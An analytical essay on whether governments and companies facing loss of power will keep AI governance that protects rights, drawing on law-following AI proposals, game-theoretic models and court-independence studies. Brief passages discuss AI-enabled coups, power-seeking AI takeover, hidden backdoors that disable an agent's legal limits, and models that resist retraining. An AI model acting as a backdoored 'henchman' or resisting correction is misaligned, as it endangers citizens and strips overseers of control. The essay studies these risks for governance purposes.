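# Whether powerful actors who may lose power will keep AI governance that protects rights

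## What are the institutions at issue, and who could keep or remove them?

AI governance consists of the laws, court powers, audits, company rules and technical limits that determine what AI systems may do and on whose orders. Part of it protects people from whoever commands those systems. As with any constitution, the people this part restrains are often strong enough to remove it. One hope is that they will keep it out of self-interest, because they may need its protection themselves one day. For example, a government that could lose the next election may be about to put AI agents (systems that carry out whole tasks rather than only answer questions) to work in its tax office, police and army. It has to decide whether those agents should refuse unlawful orders, including its own.

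Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders today. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a navy commando unit to kill a political rival. Whether or not the president could stand trial, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Prison does not deter an AI agent, and if its makers train it only for loyalty, it becomes what O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps the person it works for. Routine cases may matter more than the assassination. For example, a tax agency's AI agents could pick the government's opponents for audit and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge in court. The alternative is a "law-following AI", which Herbosch, Latsonas and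 colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI*, define as an agent that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means to lawful ends.

While the government in the example is in office, a law-following agent can only get in its way. After a defeat, the same agent, now working for the other side, may protect the former ministers from a partisan audit. The wish to keep a protection for this reason is the insurance motive. The comparison with insurance is imperfect because an insurer has to pay a valid claim, whereas the next government may retrain the agents. Accepting the constraint now therefore helps the ministers later only if the protection outlasts the handover.

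A power holder is whoever can currently remove or ignore a protection. Here that is the government, but it could also be a company's leadership, a leading state or, in some arguments, an AI system. A rights-protecting institution is any rule or body that limits what a power holder may do to others, such as a court that can free a prisoner, a law that limits surveillance, an independent audit of a developer's models, or a refusal that the developer trained into an AI agent.

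The US Congress faced a rough version of this choice in 2026, with Republicans in control of both chambers and the White House. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with rules for military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon and shut it down, and the military would have to keep records of how the system chose its targets. The draft also forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of the language came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. (The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so nobody should mistake it for a pacifist document.)

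Five months later the Republicans lost both chambers, AP reported in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm publication, explains that they keep their majorities until January 3, 2027, and that if Congress has not enacted the bill by then, it expires and Democrats start again. In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

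This is an imperfect example of insurance for two reasons. First, if Republicans lose Congress, the other party does not gain command of the military, because the president stays in office until January 2029. A Republican senator who wanted protection against misuse of military AI would be insuring against whoever wins the 2028 election, so the relevant loss is that of the presidency. Second, the Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills were, although protection from such surveillance is what a party out of power would seem to need most.

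### Who might become the weaker side

In the insurance argument, a minority is the side that no longer decides, however many people are on it. Examples include a defeated party and a company whose rival now sets the industry's terms. Almost all of humanity would be a minority if a few people with very capable AI systems made every important decision. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this danger.

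Power passes between a government and its opposition by known rules, and often on a known date. Mutual restraint is easiest to picture here, with each party leaving the other's members alone while in office because it expects the same treatment in return. The opposite is entrenchment, which means using power to make losing it unlikely or impossible. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and AI systems replace them. The next election would then matter less, even if nobody cancelled it.

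An AI developer can lose its position at any time, if a competitor's models improve faster or a large customer switches suppliers. The customer may switch because of the limits a developer sets on how its models are used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk" and quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Two developers with similar models and customers are near parity, meaning that they are roughly equal in their ability to harm, resist or do without one another. A supplier and a government that has another supplier available are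 further from parity, although the government may still find it hard to do without the first supplier. A group of former security officials pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos model, as MeriTalk reported in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

No common government can hold states to their promises. The 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can decide only by consensus, and in November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons over two years. Washington had proposed five more years of work toward a non-binding text, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that relays press reports of the talks. A leading state would therefore need to offer a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can believe because keeping it will still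 be in that state's interest or because breaking it will be impossible. A treaty whose inspectors can see every weapon comes close to this.

AI agents complicate such promises. States and companies act only through agents, and *Law-Following AI 3* points out that few will sign an agreement with a party that cannot show its AI agents will carry it out. Its example is two leading developers that consider splitting the profits from human-level AI. Each has to trust both the other's promise and the AI agents that would carry it out.

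The most extreme imbalance of power between states is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one state can impose its will on all others and keep that position. Forethought raises the possibility that very rapid AI progress could give one country such an advantage, and that whoever seized power there would effectively control the rest of the world.

People and AI systems are the most unusual pair, since people now decide nearly everything. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. If AI systems ever became more powerful than humans, humans would be in the position of a minority, and the protections that mattered would be the ones that still bound the AI systems. 80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI systems first on its list of problems, and adds that some of the dynamics that could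 let such systems seize power could just as well help the humans who control them do so.

### Who can take a protection away

How much a protection is worth as insurance depends on how many hands it takes to undo it.

| Who can remove it | Example | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| A company alone | A model specification | A new text and another round of training |
| A government alone | An executive order or a department's directive | A signature |
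| Several bodies together | A statute or a constitution | Votes in a legislature, often with other consents |
| Nobody easily | A technical lock | Breaking or rebuilding the system |

A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a developer's document that sets out how its AI system should behave. Forethought wants these documents to include rules against helping with a coup. It also describes how such a rule might be left out. In its scenario, some engineers at a leading company ask for ethical limits beyond the law, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity, and no one outside the company has a vote.

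A directive inside a government is hardly more secure. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch wrote in March 2026 that a January departmental memo had "apparently removed" the requirement, but that summer the Arms Control Association still described it as established in the directive. A rule offers little protection to a future minority if two organisations that follow the subject closely disagree about whether it still stands. The Senate draft would put the requirement into statute, so one secretary could no longer rewrite it.

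More people have to agree to enact or repeal a statute. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make funding for government AI agents conditional on an agency proving, by a specified test, that its agents follow the law before it deploys them. But a power holder can also ignore a statute without repealing it. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the present administration has denied that Congress had the authority to limit it through some recent defence statutes, and has refused to comply with others. Congress is then left with appropriations, oversight and impeachment. This favours the funding condition, which at least rests on a power that Congress can use without the executive's cooperation.

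Powerful actors can also get around a protection by controlling how the law is interpreted. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) imagines a general who commands an automated army corps and orders it to secure the US Capitol. The general shows the coordinating AI a memorandum declaring the deployment lawful, from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, and does not know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. If the AI defers to the office, whoever controls the office can disable the protection without changing the AI or the law. If the AI trusts its own reading, it puts its judgement above that of a legitimate human authority, which many people would find at least as alarming.

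A technical lock is a limit built into software or hardware so that no single official can lift it, such as a system that refuses a forbidden task no matter who asks. Forethought lists "technically enforced terms of service" among the protections that a leader could not remove alone. That seems right about a leader, but it is less clearly true of everyone else, because whoever trains a model can usually train it again. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also worry about hidden backdoors, such as a secret phrase that turns off the legal limits. A lock that its own maker could not remove would need a model that resists retraining, yet Davidson includes accepting retraining among the things that people want from AI. So in practice, many locks would only shift the power to remove them from the person who gives the orders to the person who controls the training.

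Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that well-built safeguards are harder to remove, and that some leaders will never think of seizing power unless a clear opportunity arises.

### Why a power holder might keep one anyway

The insurance motive is a form of self-interest, and Forethought extends it even to the most powerful leaders. But a power holder may also keep a protection because it believes the protection is right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason of this sort for his company's limit on autonomous weapons, and it applies whether Anthropic expects to be ahead or behind next year. As quoted in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026), he argued that constitutional protections in the military rely on humans who would disobey illegal orders, and that fully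 autonomous weapons may remove those humans.

The remaining reason to keep a protection is compulsion by someone stronger, as when a court orders a ministry to obey a surveillance law. Compulsion can also work against a protection. Salon reported that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits. Courts have since ruled both for and against the government's designations of the company as a supply chain risk. In August a California court found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld another designation under a different statute and accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations, according to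 Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dispute continued on November 18, when the administration asked the full court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

In that litigation, 17 former national security officials, who had served under both parties, made what amounts to an insurance argument. MeriTalk reported their warning that the ruling would let "this and future administrations" punish any company that falls out of favour. A supporter of the present government who sees no harm in it having that power might still object to a future government having it.

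The main motive under test is self-interest, because it can work even if the power holder lacks good character and no stronger party constrains them. It should stop producing restraint once the power holder no longer expects to lose. Motives are hard to tell apart from outside, though. The Republican senators who accepted the Reed–Coons text may have been thinking of a future Democratic president, or may have believed in human control of weapons. They may also have wanted Democratic votes for the bill, which needed 60 votes to move forward and got 50 in July, when Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran. A single case of restraint cannot show which motive was at work, so testing self-interest requires comparing power holders who had more reason to expect defeat with those who had less.

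Do power holders who expect to lose power restrain themselves, or do they entrench their position? Does advanced AI change how likely they think they are to lose it? And does restraint depend on rivals having roughly equal power, so that it would fail just when one side pulls far ahead?

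## Why would someone in power protect rights they may need later?

Political scientists have long asked a version of this question about elections. A government that has just lost an election usually still commands the army and the police, so it is not obvious why it leaves office. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, examined more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and concluded that peaceful changes of government through elections have been relatively rare, although a country that has had one tends to have more.

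### Why losers wait and winners hold back

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski replaces the election with a coin toss that decides whether the government stays in office. The winner takes a share x, more than half, of whatever there is to divide, and the loser takes 1 − x. When the term ends, the winner is supposed to toss the coin again.

Either side could fight instead. Let V be the value to a party of all later rounds, and R what it would expect to get from violent conflict. The loser accepts defeat if (1 − x) + V is greater than its R, and the winner tosses the coin again if x + V is greater than its own R. Neither condition requires anyone to believe in democracy. The loser waits because it may win next time, and the winner gives up office because staying would provoke a fight that could leave it worse off than a term in opposition would.

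Choosing governments by coin toss also removes the usual reason to expect them to behave decently, which is that they want to be re-elected. Przeworski argues that they may still moderate themselves. Even if the incumbent can make x as large as it likes and can weight the coin, it is better off leaving the loser something when a rebellion would harm both sides enough.

Fearon (2006) turned this into a formula in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. Let w be a party's chance of winning each election, q its chance of seizing power for good by force, and α the share of national wealth that the fighting would destroy. Both parties prefer elections as long as w is between (1 − α)q and (1 − α)q + α. For instance, if a party with allies in the army has an 80% chance of winning a fight that would destroy a quarter of the country's wealth, both parties prefer elections when that party's chance of winning each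 one is between 60% and 85%. Below 60%, that party prefers to fight, and above 85% its rival does, because the rival's chance of winning elections is so low that even a 20% chance of winning a fight is better.

Fearon doubts that this explains elections. If the threat of rebellion is what disciplines a government, the parties could agree on a fixed split and skip the voting, and cautious parties would prefer that to a gamble. Przeworski answers that no agreement can cover everything. Whoever decides the matters it leaves out can use them to grow stronger, until the agreement no longer binds, so the parties take turns deciding them. Fearon replies that elections would be "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" if they only served to randomise. He may be right about elections, but Przeworski's point about what agreements leave out seems important for AI. Davidson's general, with the friendly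 legal memorandum, exploits the kind of case that a rulebook leaves open.

Przeworski later argued, in *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), that parties in rich countries comply with election results because fighting them would risk too much. He also argued that parties limit themselves to what the other side will tolerate, so democracy can last without a constitution. On this view, a written protection mostly records a balance that already exists.

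All of this gives a winner a reason to fear what the loser could do to it today, whereas the insurance motive concerns a later defeat. In a democracy, a winner usually has both reasons for restraint, but when the loser is too weak to fight, only the prospect of losing office can restrain the winner.

### Courts as insurance

Scholars worked out the insurance motive in most detail by studying independent courts. In an early account that had little to do with rights, William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1975 that legislators make deals with interest groups, and that a deal is worth more if it lasts. For example, an industry will give more for a tax exemption if judges will still enforce it after the friendly legislators have retired. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, object that this ignores a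 collective-action problem. Every legislature may gain if all legislatures leave the courts alone, but each would gain most by pressuring the judges while the others refrain.

J. Mark Ramseyer looked for the answer in whether parties take turns in power. *When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 2001) uses the theory of repeated games to explain why judges fared differently in Japan in the 1920s, in Japan between 1950 and 1990, and in the US federal courts. The book chapter *Judges and Politicians* summarises the Japanese part of the argument, which is that the Liberal Democratic Party did not fear ending up in opposition, so it saw no need to offer independent courts. Tom Ginsburg named this explanation political insurance and used it to explain why constitutional review emerged in East Asia.

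Politicians may use independent courts to insure a policy, their party's access to power or their own liberty. The value of this insurance depends on how likely defeat is and how bad it would be. In return, they accept the limits that the court places on the government in the meantime. Independent courts can also emerge even if nobody wanted insurance. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* (Boston, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) describes independence as a by-product of fragmented legislatures, which pass few laws, leave disputes to judges and are too divided to punish them.

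An independent court can't protect a party that has lost power if the new government packs the court as soon as it takes office, just as AI agents can't if the new government retrains them. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argues that the new government has a reason to leave the court alone, since it may also lose power and need the court's protection. In his account, the parties use an independent judiciary to enforce mutual restraint.

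Stephenson finds that governments keep accepting limits from independent courts only under certain conditions. Political competition has to be real, because otherwise one side accepts the limits while in power and never needs the protection. Judges have to be fairly moderate, since a court that blocks most of what a party wants in government may hurt that party more than it could ever help it in opposition. The parties also have to care about the future and dislike risk.

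### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes it possible to see how much of each condition is necessary. Two parties compete for power over many periods. The one in power can respect a protection or ignore it, with these results in each period:

| | Holder restrains itself | Holder does not |
|---|---|---|
| Party in power gets | 7 | 10 |
| Party out of power gets | 3 | −4 |

In each period, the parties swap places with probability p. Both parties multiply the value of a payoff by δ for each period they must wait for it. If either party ignores the protection once, nobody respects it again.

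Restraint costs a party 3 in each period that it spends in power (10 − 7), and saves it 7 in each period that it spends out of power (3 rather than −4). Let I be the number of periods that the party now in power can expect to spend in power, with the later ones discounted by δ, and O the number it can expect to spend out of power. The party should restrain itself if

7 × O ≥ 3 × I.

To compare O with I, consider the opposition. One party's time out of power is the other's time in power, so O is also the time in power that the opposition can expect. In the next period the opposition will either still be in opposition, with probability 1 − p, and can again expect O, or it will have taken over, with probability p, and can expect I. Therefore

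O = δ × [(1 − p) × O + p × I], which gives O / I = δp / (1 − δ + δp).

Putting this into the first condition gives 7δp ≥ 3(1 − δ + δp), and so

p ≥ 3(1 − δ) / 4δ.

With δ at 0.9, restraint is worthwhile if the chance of losing power is at least 0.3 / 3.6, or about 8%, in each period. At that threshold, the party expects the equivalent of seven periods in power and three out, so it gives up 21 and saves 21. A less patient party, with δ at 0.7, needs the chance to be at least 0.9 / 2.8, or about 32%, before it will hold back. If δ is below 0.6, even a 50% chance in each period is not enough.

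If p is zero, the party is never out of power and restraint costs it 3 in every period for no return. Patience cannot repair this, because there is no bad future for a patient party to worry about. (How AI might bring p close to zero is a separate matter.)

The 8% may seem low, since a party in that position will stay in power for twelve periods on average. It is low partly because the punishment for a breach never ends. If the parties could forgive one another after a few periods, the punishment would be milder, and the danger of defeat would have to be greater to deter a breach. Real breaches may be hard to forgive, however. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, an explainer of Przeworski's work, describes how cooperation can break down once one American party tries to overturn an election. The other party concludes that it may never win again if its rival returns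 to office and rigs the system, so it too becomes less willing to follow the rules, which confirms the rival's fears.

The severity of defeat matters as much as its likelihood. If the loss from an unrestrained opponent is 14 rather than 7, the threshold at δ = 0.9 falls from about 8% to about 3%. If the loss is only 3, so that a breach moves 3 from the weaker party to the stronger, restraint is never worthwhile, however patient the parties are. The party in power has its turn first, so it always expects to spend more of its discounted time in power than out of it. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the weaker party loses more from abuse than the stronger party gains. Many violations of rights meet this condition. For example, a prisoner loses far more from a wrongful sentence than a minister gains. Where the loss and gain are equal, restraint can still be worthwhile under Stephenson's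 condition about risk, because a cautious party minds losing 3 when it is already badly off more than it enjoys gaining 3 when it is well off.

### When the successor or the holder changes the odds

In this example, Stephenson's answer to the successor problem fails if either party would be too secure in power, because mutual restraint lasts only when both risk losing office. Suppose the opposition, once in power, would face only a 2% chance of losing it in each period. With δ at 0.9, it would expect at most 0.18 periods out of power for each period in power, but restraint is worthwhile only at about 0.43 or more. It will therefore drop the protection as soon as it takes office. The present government can foresee that it will get −4 after a defeat whatever it does now, so it has no reason to hold back either.

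A protection that is physically or politically hard to remove could help a government even against a hostile successor, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that the parties looked only one period ahead and hoped that the court would survive the handover. If the court were certain to survive, giving up 3 now to save 7 later would make sense at δ = 0.9 only if the chance of defeat were at least 48%. If the court had an even chance of surviving, the government would have to be about 95% sure of losing. The argument depends mostly on the many later rounds in which the successor needs the protection too.

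So far, neither party has been able to change p. But a party in power often can, for example by using loyal judges to disqualify opponents. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and the chance of losing power is 20% per period, well above the 8% threshold. Restraint is then worth 54.3 to the party in power, and a breach that leaves p unchanged is worth 45.2. If the breach also cuts the chance of losing power to 10%, for this party and for whichever party holds power later, the breach is worth 55.0. The party then does better to entrench itself, even though it had more reason than most to want insurance.

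*Judges and Politicians* develops this worry into a rival theory about countries that are neither settled democracies nor settled dictatorships. In these countries, the theory goes, political competition makes courts less independent because weak incumbents need obedient courts more than strong ones do. A government with a comfortable lead can tolerate losing a few cases. A government that fears defeat may also fear that any election could be the last, which makes the example's long series of later rounds doubtful. Both theories start from the fear of losing power, and whether a government responds with insurance or entrenchment depends on which would hurt it less.

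The example also unrealistically treats restraint as all or nothing. In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul let the party in power divide a fixed sum however it likes in each period, while the two parties' political strength rises and falls by chance. They look for the best division that neither side would want to break. In the published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), they find that the ruling party's share depends on its present strength and on whether it was stronger earlier in the same spell in office. One way to understand this is that a party at its peak has to receive a generous share to stay in the bargain, and the bargain lets it keep some of that share when its strength declines.

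Dixit and colleagues also find that constitutional supermajority rules, which are meant to limit the use of power, can produce less compromise. The invented numbers show how something similar could happen, though they don't reproduce the proof. Suppose a legal rule guarantees the weaker party 0 rather than −4 if mutual restraint breaks down, while the party in power still gets 10. A party then gains only 3 from restraint in each period out of power, which is never enough to make restraint worthwhile. Both parties stop restraining themselves, and the weaker one gets 0 instead of 3. This suggests that a partial safeguard can displace a fuller one that both sides were keeping voluntarily.

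### Why rights for everyone, and not only for the ruler?

A ruler who fears prosecution needs only immunity for itself, not fair courts for the whole country. In the example, a party with guaranteed immunity would get 10 in power by ignoring everyone else's protection and still get 3 when out of power. That beats mutual restraint, so a purely selfish party would choose immunity if it could get it. The ministers might ask for tax agency AI agents that refuse to audit former ministers, without protecting the rest of the opposition.

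Those in power might not get immunity, because it is also a promise that their successor has to keep. An opposition that has spent years at −4 has little reason to honour a privilege it never shared. A government may also be unable to name in advance everyone it will want to protect. Its donors, relatives and junior officials could all become targets, and a list long enough to cover them would resemble a general rule.

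A pact between the parties is harder to rule out. The leaders of both could exempt each other and go on treating everyone else as they please. Their mutual restraint would work, but citizens who never expect to hold power would gain nothing from it. The insurance argument therefore extends to ordinary people only where their protection is hard to separate from the protection politicians want for themselves.

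Politicians do seem to have ways of protecting constitutional courts while still interfering with lower ones. Ran Hirschl, whose work the same chapter discusses, argues that politicians accept limits on their power to preserve their policies after they leave office. According to the chapter, most insurance theories concern constitutional courts, whose rulings bind later governments. An ordinary trial in a lower court usually binds only the parties, so a government that expects to lose power has less to gain by not interfering. It could strengthen the constitutional court in public while still pressing local judges for favorable verdicts. Similarly, a government could ban the use of AI systems to cancel elections while quietly letting AI agents choose whom to audit.

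### Who punishes a breach

In the two-party example, the opposition punishes a breach when it next comes to power. Citizens who will never govern have to punish a government some other way, usually by resisting together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem. Fearon describes its model of a constitution as a repeated game in which two social groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either.

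Each group would have to take a risk for the other. A ruler who takes one group's land does no direct harm to the second group, and may even offer it a share. But the first group is too weak to resist without the second. Weingast argues that such differences in position make it hard for citizens to resist together without some central arrangement. When they do manage it, respecting both groups is in the ruler's interest, even if the ruler never expects to become weak, because people who are not yet victims can be expected to act.

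Fearon shows how hard it is for citizens to coordinate against a ruler, even when they all have the same interests. In his model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens and keeps the rest. Each citizen can protest at some personal risk or burden, but the ruler falls only if enough of them do. One possible outcome is that the ruler takes everything, because nobody wants to be the only protester. This is the only outcome if citizens can see only their own share and small protests go unnoticed. Regular elections help by giving everyone the same signal. Even citizens who don't know whether the government is robbing their neighbours can see that it has cancelled a scheduled election.

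A written right can be a signal in the same way if people agree on what would violate it. If specialists cannot agree on whether the Pentagon still requires human judgment over the use of force, a crowd seems unlikely to gather on the day that rule lapses. A general right also has an advantage over immunity for politicians because more people can recognise its breach as a threat to themselves.

The same reasoning applies inside a government. Dragu and Polborn (2021) consider officials ordered to violate someone's rights. An official who refuses alone may lose their job, but if all the officials refuse, the ruler cannot carry out the policy. Dragu and Polborn argue that well-publicised human rights laws can help officials predict one another's refusals, provided everyone knows the laws and knows that everyone else knows them. If AI agents replaced those officials, stopping the policy would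 depend on the agents refusing.

Przeworski thinks elections also help people judge who would win a fight. From the result, each side can estimate roughly how many people would resist it, which he compares with the old description of ballots as "paper stones". He adds that elections stop providing this information when the ability to wage war becomes professional and technical, because the number of people on each side is then a poor guide to who would win.

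### Choosing rules before anyone knows their position

Another argument for protecting rights also appeals to the chance of being weak, and people often confuse it with mutual restraint. It is based on the rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be strong or weak. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. He meant it as a test of fairness and did not claim that anyone had ever made such a choice.

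Using the same invented numbers, suppose that two parties write a constitution before the first election, that each thinks it equally likely to win, and that the winner will govern for good. Each party expects 3 without the protection (the average of 10 and −4) and 5 with it (the average of 7 and 3), so both vote for it. A party will want the protection as long as its chance of winning is no more than 70%. Rawls gave the people behind his veil of ignorance no odds at all and argued that they should look to the worst position, which makes the case for the protection even stronger because the loser gets 3 with it and −4 without it.

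Parties behind the veil can agree to the protection without being patient or taking turns in power, but they must be really unsure of where they will end up. That condition is hard to meet when they can read opinion polls, and a party that is 80% sure of winning will vote against the protection. The veil also gives nobody a reason to keep the agreement after it lifts. The winner in this example will govern permanently, and from its first day in office it gains 3 in every period by breaking the agreement.

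Mutual restraint, by contrast, can protect rights even when the parties know exactly who is in power, because each party has a reason to keep the protection even when it could break it. But this requires many more rounds, a sufficient chance of losing power in each round, and a way to notice a breach.

Constitution writers can combine the two by agreeing on a rule while they are uncertain who will win and relying on later elections to preserve it. This works only if whoever is in power is likely enough to lose those elections. Two parties with δ at 0.9 might sincerely agree to the protection before the first vote, when each has an even chance of winning. But if whoever is in power turns out to have only a 5% chance of losing it in each period, below the 8% needed to make restraint worthwhile, the winner will do better by breaking the agreement, even though signing it made sense at the time.

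## Do rulers who expect to lose office in fact build protections?

Political scientists have tested whether fear of defeat leads governments to protect courts or to control them by comparing countries where rulers face different risks of losing power, and their results conflict. Nearly all of this evidence concerns courts, because no other rights-protecting institution has such a long record in so many countries.

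### Does the insurance pay out?

An independent court works as insurance only if it can help a ruler after he or she loses office. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, tested this with data on what happened to leaders who left office between 1960 and 2004. Leaders were significantly more likely to escape punishment where courts were more independent.

An earlier version of the analysis covered 1,077 leaders up to 2000, about a quarter of whom were punished with exile, prison or death in the year after leaving office. After an adjustment for whether the country was a democracy, a leader had about a 65% chance of escaping punishment where courts were least independent and at least a 97% chance where they were most independent. Adjusting for national income as well raised the first figure to 77%, so some of the apparent benefit of independent courts may come from living in a rich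 country.

Even the smaller gap may not be due to judges, because countries that leave their courts alone may also be ones where few people want to jail the last president. The test also counts a guilty leader who avoids prison as a success. That makes sense for testing self-interest, since a corrupt minister wants protection at least as much as an honest one, but it doesn't show whether the same courts protect anyone else.

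Autocrats have the most to insure against. More than 40% of those who lost power between 1960 and 2000 suffered one of the three punishments, compared with about 5% of leaders who left office in countries that remained democratic.

### Competition and courts in democracies

If rulers protect courts as insurance against losing office, courts should be more independent where elections are closer. Stephenson found support for this in a comparison of 159 countries, but Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, suspected that the effect depends on the kind of democracy. Aydın's study covers 97 countries and uses averages for 2000 to 2008. It measures independence with a World Economic Forum survey in which experts rated their own country's judiciary from 0 (heavily influenced by politicians, citizens or firms) to 10 (entirely independent). Scores ranged from 0.64 in Venezuela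 to 9.09 in Denmark.

Aydın measured competition by the gap in seats between the largest party or bloc and the runner-up, because a narrow gap makes the next election harder to predict. A regression then allowed the effect of competition to vary with the level of democracy, which Aydın built from Freedom House ratings of free expression, free association and personal rights. (The full Freedom House score already includes the rule of law, so using it would have put judicial independence on both sides of the equation.)

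In a hypothetical weak democracy, going from the least to the most competition lowered the predicted independence of the courts from about 6 to 2. In an otherwise identical strong democracy, it raised predicted independence from about 4 to 7. Competition had no clear effect in democracies of intermediate strength.

Those numbers are probably less precise than they look. Only 13 of the 97 countries fell in the lower half of the competition scale, so the predictions for uncompetitive countries rest on very few cases. Aydın required contested elections in which the opposition had some chance, but the sample still includes some doubtful democracies. The lowest democracy score belonged to Cameroon, where the same president has ruled since 1982. The result depends heavily on counting electoral authoritarian regimes, such as Russia and Kazakhstan, as democracies. It may therefore apply more to governments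 that hold elections they do not intend to lose than to young democracies in general.

Rulers should also care about how painful defeat would be, not only how close elections are, because insurance is worth more when defeat would be more painful, as in the worked example. The study behind *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance* (Epperly and Zeng, 2024) combines the two. It multiplies the strength of the opposition in the legislature by one plus the share of the country's post-war leaders who ended up in prison, in exile or dead. If the opposition holds 40% of the seats in each of two countries, a country that has punished all its former leaders scores 0.8 and one that has punished none scores 0.4.

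The study covers 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, with more than 2,200 observations, each covering one country in one year. It compares each country with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences such as legal tradition. Courts became more independent as the score rose. In the version designed to isolate cause and effect, a rise in the score from the lower quartile (0.37) to the upper quartile (0.57) went with a large increase in judicial independence, of one standard deviation.

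That version relies on debatable assumptions. Epperly and Zeng needed something that changes a ruler's fear of defeat but has no other effect on judges. They used oil production and foreign aid, which help governments win elections without raising taxes, and combined each with the fate of former leaders in neighbouring countries. But a government can also use oil money to influence judges, and whatever endangers leaders in neighbouring countries may also endanger courts at home. A statistical test of these assumptions came close to rejecting them (p = 0.08). The test could also miss an error common to both measures, and both include the neighbours' record.

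The by-product explanation from Boston and colleagues would also fit these results, because in their model competition for seats can increase judicial independence regardless of how likely the government is to change. If they are right, some governments that appear to be protecting the courts as insurance against losing office would have attacked them if they had had the votes.

### Autocrats who may fall

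Autocrats rarely lose power in elections, so seat counts are a poor measure of how safe they are. Davis (2024), in *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, instead estimated their risk from things an autocrat could observe, using a survival model that related the collapse of autocratic regimes to the leader's age, civil unrest and economic crisis. Davis then used a regression to relate the estimated risk to judicial independence across 2,212 country-years between 1960 and 2010. The regression controlled for national income, the age of the court, the type of regime and the leader's time in office.

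Autocrats at greater risk of losing office had slightly more independent courts. Each one-unit increase in estimated risk was associated with a 0.015 increase in judicial independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is statistically significant, but the difference would be hard to notice in any single country. Personalist regimes, where nobody else in the government can constrain the leader, scored 0.026 below the comparison group.

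The estimate of risk is also fairly crude. Economic crisis had no significant effect on collapse, so the estimate mostly reflects the leader's age and the amount of political violence in the country. An old autocrat may have looser control of the judges for reasons unrelated to insurance. The collapses in the data also include coups and foreign interventions, after which a court might be little help because people who take power by force are unlikely to be deterred by a judge.

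Gibler, Randazzo and Reid are more sceptical in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*. They accept earlier findings that insurance does not adequately explain independent courts until a state democratises, and argue that the effect of political competition depends on the type of regime and on social divisions. Davis finds only a small effect, so the two positions are fairly close.

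### Popova's opposing theory

The rival theory in *Judges and Politicians* comes from Maria Popova, a political scientist at McGill University, and covers countries between settled democracy and settled dictatorship. She calls it a theory of strategic pressure. It starts from the favours an obedient judge can do for a government before an election, such as striking a rival from the ballot or fining a newspaper so heavily that it closes. These favours are worth more in a close race.

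A close race also gives the government a stake in more court cases. For example, a president who is sure of a large majority can ignore a dispute over one candidate's registration in a provincial district, but one who needs every seat cannot. Finally, Popova argues that weak governments in these countries are no more likely than strong ones to suffer for pressuring judges, so as competition grows, the benefits of interference rise while the risk stays about the same.

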